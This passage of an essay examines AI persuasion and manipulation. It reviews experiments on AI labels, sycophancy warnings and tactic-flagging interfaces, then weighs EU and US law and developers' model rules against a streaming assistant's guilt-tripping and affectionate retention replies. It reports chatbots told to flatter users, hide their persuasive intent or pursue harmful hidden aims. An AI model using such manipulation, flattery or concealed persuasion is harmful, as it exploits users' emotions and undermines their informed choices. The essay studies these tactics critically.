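Even if the customer had knowingly switched on a warm and admiring assistant, the company would need to ask her something like "May we use your fondness for the assistant to keep you paying?" before using it to stop her leaving. If the company doesn't ask because it expects most customers to refuse, it can't claim that they would have agreed.

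## Do disclosure and warnings weaken the influence in practice?

Valid consent requires information, which a company would supply through disclosure. The streaming company could tell the subscriber, just above the guilt reply, that she is talking to an AI, or that the company uses this reply because it keeps customers. Either disclosure would be honest, but we need experiments to find out whether it would help her.

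Such a line could make her more aware of the influence, make her approve of it less, or reduce its effect on her. These outcomes often occur separately. Janice, who cancelled her holiday in Brazil, may have known exactly what her father was doing and still given in. The subscriber approves of her exercise coach and wants it to influence her. So a study that measures only whether people noticed a label or disliked what they read on it can't show whether the label protected anyone.

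### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label changed this by about 0.1 points compared with no label. Most people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

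Some earlier research seems to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that people are often more sceptical of messages labelled as coming from an AI. But someone can call an argument weak and still move closer to its conclusion. In one study from the survey, people thought the AI source was less competent but were just as willing to use its advice.

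### Saying what the system is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured awareness, approval and resistance in a single experiment. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third saw the same label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend, its method and its orders to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

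| Outcome | Effect of the AI label | Further effect of showing the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt (7-point scale) | No reliable change | +0.71 |
| Rating of the conversation as manipulative (7-point scale) | No reliable change | +0.62 |
| Acceptance of the campaign's methods | No reliable change | Lower |
| Movement towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) | No reliable change | −6.8 |

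The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did give people new information, and they cut the average change in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. They also made people want stronger penalties for the campaign. Because the third group learned the aim, the method and the concealment at once, we can't tell which of these mattered most.

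A vaguer warning may work nearly as well. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side. This warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale in the pooled results. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

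In these conversations, part of the influence depended on people not knowing, or not thinking about, what the system was doing. The influence that remained after the warning may have come from reasons people still found good. But the experiments don't show whether warned people rejected the bad arguments and kept the good ones, or just became harder to persuade.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives reason to worry that warnings can also weaken truthful corrections. The study's 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to correct the view while staying truthful. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction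 by 28%. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22% after the strongest one. People who read the strongest warning also wrote and argued more.

A warning is therefore a form of influence too. Somebody who wanted the public to ignore accurate information could issue one.

### Warnings that didn't help

In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group saw "Sponsored" labels and a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of people whose chatbot promoted books without disclosure. The difference was not statistically significant, but the published standard errors are consistent with a fall as large as about 12 percentage points.

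The labels raised the average score for correctly identifying promoted books from 18% to 35%, which is still low for people who could see the labels. When the researchers later revealed the promotion in full, the share of people who kept their book fell about as much as it had without a warning. Perhaps many had seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice.

I suspect disclosure worked better in politics than in shopping because people discussing politics could fall back on the opinion they started with, whereas the shoppers faced thousands of unfamiliar books and had no other adviser. If that's right, disclosure is most useful to people who have something else to rely on. The subscriber could rely on her own viewing record, if the assistant shows it to her.

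Warnings also failed with the writing assistant that suggested one-sided text. In the second experiment in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, Dolan reports. Even people who distrust the assistant may find its influence hard to discount, because they work its suggestions into their own essays and may come to think of those sentences as theirs.

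### Hiding an influence can weaken it

Concealing its influence does not always benefit a company. In another group in the e-book experiment, the chatbot had instructions to hide its persuasive intent. The score for identifying promoted books fell to 9.5%, but the share of people choosing a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%. The chatbot apparently had to push less to avoid notice.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a longer test, in which 3,160 recruits first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36, about ten times as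 much.

The open conversation was also more concentrated, so secrecy doesn't explain the whole difference. But on this evidence, a persuader who can argue openly may have more influence than one who has to stay hidden, even if disclosure halves that influence.

### Nudges with a notice attached

To test whether disclosure weakens a nudge, researchers compare the nudge alone with the same nudge plus a notice explaining it, such as a message saying that a default is meant to encourage a particular choice. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications, covering 15,855 people. People followed the disclosed nudges slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations, although the philosopher Luc Bovens had suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark".

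That advantage may not be real. Two corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, reduced it to about zero, though a third increased it. Some notices also asked people outright to help the researchers. The safer conclusion is that disclosure doesn't weaken these nudges much. An earlier review, *Transparency and nudging*, also concluded this.

People may follow a disclosed default because they take it as advice. *Nudgeability* describes experiments in which preselecting university courses was more effective when the notice named the university administration as the source. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteering information about a default made people more likely to accept it.

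Whether people approve of a nudge is a separate question from whether it influences them. In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, telling shoppers about a default in a pre-packed grocery cart made them more willing to accept it. Across the studies that Bruns and colleagues combined, however, disclosure had no reliable effect on how people perceived the nudges or reacted to them.

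An influence that persists after full disclosure doesn't depend on being hidden. The disclosure hasn't protected the person from it, but whether she needed protection depends on why she went along. An employee who reads that her employer chose a pension default to encourage saving, and leaves it in place, may be taking sensible advice. If a subscriber reads that the company preselected "Keep my plan" because few people change it, and presses "Continue" because she is tired, the notice hasn't helped her. Experiments that measure only compliance can't distinguish these two cases.

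Of the 117 results, 103 concern defaults, and only two of the studies were field experiments with real consequences. We can learn little from these studies about an assistant that keeps changing its wording until something works on a particular user.

### Flattery and affection

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout. One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Another warned that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The third gave the same warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

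The first banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. But the warnings didn't reliably change how right people thought they had been in the quarrel or how willing they were to make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change people's view of the chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence for this is strong for making amends, where the warnings had effects close to zero. It is weaker for feeling right, which the two warnings lowered by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the 0.11 by which they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity. The warnings may therefore have a small protective effect, but the experiment gives no sign of a large one.

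The difficulty may partly be that these warnings describe a general tendency. Somebody can accept that the chatbot flatters people and still think they were right in this quarrel. The warnings also left people feeling just as understood. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery affected people's behaviour even though they recognised it as insincere. Showing users what the chatbot would have told the other person in the quarrel might help more.

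The experiment with the "AI, not human" banner is also the closest test of the reminders that some companion chatbots give their users, but its participants had only one conversation about a quarrel and no relationship with the chatbot. Still, there is little reason to expect much from such reminders. The Replika user who felt responsible for his companion already knew that it was a program. Telling users why training favoured affectionate replies would be more informative, but nobody seems to have tested how that affects their attachment.

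### Pointing out tactics during the conversation

Most warnings come before a conversation or stay the same throughout it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an interface that comments on each reply as it arrives. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice interrupts the user to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marks any reply that contains emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who click on a reply see the phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting them and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label shows how many replies have used these tactics.

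The researchers tested the interface on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half the participants had the interface.

- **Awareness:** People with the interface rated the advice as more biased, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.3.
- **Approval:** They had less trust in the chatbot's intentions, at 3.5 compared with 5.0, and thought it less ethical.
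- **Resistance:** Their beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points without the interface.

This is a reduction of 78%, the largest in any of these experiments. The percentage is less certain than the 12-point difference, because the software offered people topics on which their initial ratings were low. Some of the rise in both groups may just be low ratings moving back towards the average.

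Nobody checked what people did later, so it is unknown whether their decisions changed. They said they were less likely to act on the advice, but this effect was smaller than the effect on their opinion of the chatbot. Few people confronted the chatbot about its motives. In about 40% of their messages, counting those sent before the first notice, people carried on without any resistance.

The interface also displayed the tactic and aim that the chatbot had planned before writing each reply. In ordinary use, a company that is manipulating its customers is unlikely to reveal that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than chance would predict.

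No group received a single plain warning instead of the full interface. Most people would discount advice after learning that the adviser had a harmful aim, so the tags may have added little to the effect of knowing that.

### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

Most of these experiments on AI measured what people said they believed. People who have just read a warning about manipulation may not want to admit that manipulation worked on them, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. Changes in opinion may also be a poor guide to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective way to get them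 to sign a petition. A warning that halves the change in people's opinions might therefore have much less effect on what they sign or buy. In the e-book experiment, where people made a real choice, the disclosure had no reliable effect.

Researchers have tested disclosure most directly on political argument and defaults. They have done much less work on flattery and almost none on attachment. Most experiments on AI warnings lasted a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. A subscriber who talks to an assistant every evening would see the same notice about 180 times in six months.

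## What do laws and developers' rules require, and where do they rely on consent?

Several recent laws require little more of chatbot companies than a notice, which is one of the easiest things for a law to require. The European Union's AI Act goes further and bans some manipulation. A user's consent matters under only some of these rules.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU prohibits. Its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025 to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that three further conditions must all hold:

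- **Technique:** The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- **Material distortion:** The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- **Significant harm:** The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

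The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a separate condition and describes the threshold for the ban as high.

The Act doesn't define manipulative techniques. The Commission takes them to be techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. In its examples, one system plays background sounds that make users anxious, and another tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data. Neither technique depends on falsehood. The ban can also cover influence that people know about but can't resist, which conflicts with the view that manipulation has to be hidden.

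The Commission bases its account of material distortion partly on consumer law. Regulators only have to prove that the technique could have changed somebody's decision, not that it did. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the group affected, but they can consider a particular individual when a system tailors its influence. The guidelines also cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

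Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, the system must also distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but it need not impair their ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves. Loneliness doesn't count as such a vulnerability, since anyone can be lonely. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely adult could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

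### Why the ban doesn't require intent

In the Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody means to manipulate, because the Act covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and legislators later added the words about effects.

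The European Commission accepts that a system could learn manipulative techniques from its training data or human feedback without its maker intending it. The streaming assistant's guilt-inducing reply could therefore count as manipulative even if nobody at the company chose it.

Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This brings the law close to treating a system as manipulative when its designers were careless. That standard works better for deciding which company to fine than for defining manipulation.

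### Lawful persuasion and consent

The ban doesn't cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. A system that persuades lawfully may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to decide. Manipulation is usually covert, exploits weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. By this standard, an assistant that gives sound reasons but hides that a sponsor is paying for it to promote one option isn't clearly persuading lawfully.

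Consent helps determine whether a technique is allowed in some cases. Under the guidelines, an app that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster isn't manipulative if it operates transparently and users give free and informed consent. Subliminal techniques in psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation are also lawful if they meet medical standards, including explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative.

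The language app is a slightly awkward example because the Act lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, so showing that the app isn't manipulative doesn't fully explain why the ban doesn't cover it. Presumably it is exempt because a learner who knowingly chose the method has made an informed decision and suffered no significant harm.

Article 5(1)(a) itself contains no exception for consent. A user's agreement is better understood as evidence that the conditions of the ban aren't met, and that evidence may be weak if the user later becomes unable to resist. The exercise coach that the subscriber asked to nag her would probably be lawful, but a companion app that made her dependent on it and seriously ill as a result could not rely on her earlier consent.

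Some influence is outside the ban even without consent. In another of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers this lawful because it benefits users' health and any discomfort is temporary, and it doesn't mention whether they agreed to the technique. Article 5 wouldn't help a user here who wanted the final say over how the chatbot influenced her.

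### The cancellation example under the AI Act

None of the five replies to the subscriber is likely to break the ban, because $15 a month isn't significant harm for most people, though the guilt reply might meet the other conditions. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but each case must also involve material and significant effects on individuals. So if the guilt reply persuaded 60,000 customers to pay for one unwanted month, the total of $900,000 probably wouldn't be enough.

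The affectionate reply comes closest to a breach. The Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to consequences such as suicidal behaviour. But under the same guidelines, the ban does not cover a human-like companion that makes people more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment. For a subscriber who enjoys the evening chats and could give them up, the affectionate reply is probably lawful.

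The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. National authorities enforce the bans and can act on a complaint from anyone affected. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

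The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists no change to the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The amendment made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include many popular chatbots.

It also added two bans to Article 5, in force since 2 December 2026. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Under the second ban, whether an image is lawful depends on the consent of the person depicted, not the user's.

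### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law may be more useful to the subscriber, since it doesn't require significant harm. The EU already bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices, and on 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the existing directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would stop traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Online platforms are already subject to a similar rule, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface.

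The proposal isn't law, and the European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. The rules would not apply until a year after they enter into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements.

Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also ban 62 specific practices in all circumstances, ten of them manipulative interface designs. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten designs from a leaked draft. They include making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and constantly pressing consumers to change a choice they have made.

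The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. This matters for the subscriber because the company wants her to keep a plan she already has. The table gives the likely results under both laws, though a court might disagree with several of them.

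| Reply | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about use, cost and new programmes | Lawful persuasion | Lawful |
| "Keep my plan" already selected | Lawful, since the harm is too small | Probably lawful, since one extra click is hardly disproportionate |
| Guilt about the small team | Lawful, since the harm is too small | Doubtful, because it presents leaving as the wrong choice |
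| Affection, and the end of the conversations | Lawful unless it leads to serious harm | Doubtful, under the general ban |
| Praise for six years of loyalty | Lawful, since the harm is too small | Probably lawful |

An assistant that kept giving her reasons to stay after she asked it to cancel would be at greater risk than any of these, even if every reason was good.

Other parts of the proposal rely on users' choices. Before using an AI agent that can make purchases, consumers would have to decide whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds of contract, or none, and they could change the setting at any time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that people could also switch off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. This criticism seems strongest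 for features that create attachment, since a user may grow too fond of an assistant to switch it off.

### What contract law overlooks

Contract law protects consent by letting people escape agreements they made because of deception or improper pressure. The legal scholar Stefano Faraoni argues that this leaves a gap, because an AI system can find what motivates a particular person and exploit it without deceiving her.

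In the guilt reply, the company told the subscriber nothing false and didn't threaten her, so she can't claim misrepresentation or duress. Even if the assistant had learned from earlier conversations that she hates letting people down, and mentioned the lost jobs for that reason, the law would still treat her decision to stay as her own.

The English doctrine of undue influence might fill part of the gap. It lets courts set aside a contract when one party has abused the other's trust, even without a lie or a threat. Courts may presume abuse if the relationship was one of trust and the transaction is hard to explain in any other way. Someone who has talked to an assistant every evening for months may well trust it. The presumption might help her if she signed over her savings, but it wouldn't help if she renewed a $15 subscription, because that is easy to explain without abuse.

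The gap would be hard to close completely, because good salespeople also find out what their customers care about. If people could escape any contract in which the seller had appealed to their motives, few sales would be secure. Faraoni's criticism of contract law's account of defective consent seems right, but any remedy would need a test for distinguishing between exploiting a motive and serving it.

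### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. Most require notices, and the stricter duties mainly protect children or people at risk of suicide. The table includes the AI Act's duty to tell people when they are talking to an AI, which has applied to new systems since August 2026.

| Law | Notice | Outright duties | Role of the user's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
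| New York, in force since November 2025 | The user is not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours | A procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts | None |
| California, in force since January 2026 | The chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could think otherwise; for known minors, also a reminder every three hours to take a break | A procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide; measures against sexual content for known minors | None |
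| Washington, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027 | Regular reminders that the chatbot is an AI | For minors, measures against manipulative ways of prolonging an emotional relationship | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The user is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | None on influence | None |

An earlier version of California's bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that restriction. Labels that only identify an AI have had little effect in experiments, so the notices in the New York and California laws probably don't protect adults much from flattery or seduction.

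Washington's law deals more directly with influence. It protects young users, but not adults, from techniques such as excessive praise meant to create attachment and feigned distress when the user wants to leave. These techniques resemble the pleas and guilt trips that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and they needn't contain a false statement.

China's internet regulator published broader draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. Providers would have to let people leave easily and would need a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child. The draft would also ban emotional manipulation outright.

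The subscriber's assistant might fall outside the New York and California laws, because both exclude chatbots that a business uses only for customer service. To rely on that exclusion, the company would have to explain why asking about her knee is part of customer service.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein (2025) thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but doubts that legislators should turn it into a single legal rule. A general ban would be vague and too broad, and the law doesn't forbid every lie or unkindness either. Sunstein therefore proposes that the law start by forbidding particular practices, including some that don't amount to fraud.

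Sunstein bases the proposal on a comparison with theft, arguing that the law should forbid people to take others' property by manipulation, as it already does by force or lies. The comparison fits cases in which a company gets money that customers wouldn't knowingly have agreed to pay. It also gives consent an obvious role, since taking what the owner freely gives isn't theft, and so nothing has been stolen from someone who asks and pays for a nagging coach.

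The comparison to theft is less helpful when the customer knows the price. The subscriber knows she will pay $15 and agrees to it, though out of guilt. We'd have to decide whether guilt made her consent invalid before we could call the company a thief. Sunstein's practical advice avoids this question, because legislators can ban practices such as guilt-tripping customers who want to cancel without deciding whether each customer consented.

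### What AI developers tell their models to do

Developers also write their own rules. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's early test for fitting emotions. The constitution also offers a rule of thumb that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

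The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or their reliance on it. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to Aylsworth's condition for justifiable manipulation. Businesses that build products on Claude can change much of its behaviour, but they can't have it manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions, so a streaming company couldn't legitimately tell Claude to send the guilt reply. These rules concern Claude's own attempts to influence people, so if the company asked it to draft a sentimental advertisement, separate rules about avoiding harm would apply.

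The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who may change them. Neither users nor businesses can remove the rule that a model must not steer people towards an agenda of its own. This rule covers psychological manipulation, selective emphasis and leaving out relevant facts. It may not cover the streaming company's wish to keep subscribers, because that agenda is the company's and not the model's.

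On sycophancy, the Model Spec says that the factual content of an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Someone who wants feedback should get a "firm sounding board" rather than automatic praise. Users can still ask for a gentler or more encouraging tone.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if somebody could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Reaching the threshold gives the company a reason to add safeguards. The threshold concerns what a model could do on a large scale, so it does not protect a single customer who is guilt-tripped. DeepMind's 2026 experiment with 10,101 people was partly an attempt to find out how to measure such abilities.

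A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI already told its models not to be sycophantic when it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw in April 2025. Developers can also rewrite their rules whenever they like, and users usually have no way to enforce them.

### Which rules can a user's agreement switch off?

| Rule | Can the user's agreement switch it off? |
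|---|---|
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | Not directly, though informed consent can help show that an influence is lawful persuasion |
| AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerable groups | No |
| Proposed ban on manipulative interfaces | No, but users would control some addictive features and the powers of shopping agents |
| Contract law | Yes, if the agreement is free of deception and improper pressure |
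| Notices on companion chatbots | No |
| Washington's protections for minors | No |
| Sunstein's right against manipulation | Probably, since theft requires a lack of consent |
| Anthropic's rule against manipulation | No, though users can ask for harsher feedback |
| OpenAI's rule against steering users | No |
| OpenAI's rule against sycophancy | Users can change the tone, but this doesn't permit changing the facts |
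| Google DeepMind's threshold | No |

Most of these rules don't let users waive their protection, so they don't rely on consent that the influence itself has shaped. But they protect people only from what they cover. The notice that her assistant is an AI, which the subscriber can't waive, gives her no grounds to object to the affectionate reply. If an adult becomes attached to a chatbot and suffers no serious harm, the laws now in force mostly let her decide what to do, including whether to keep talking to it.
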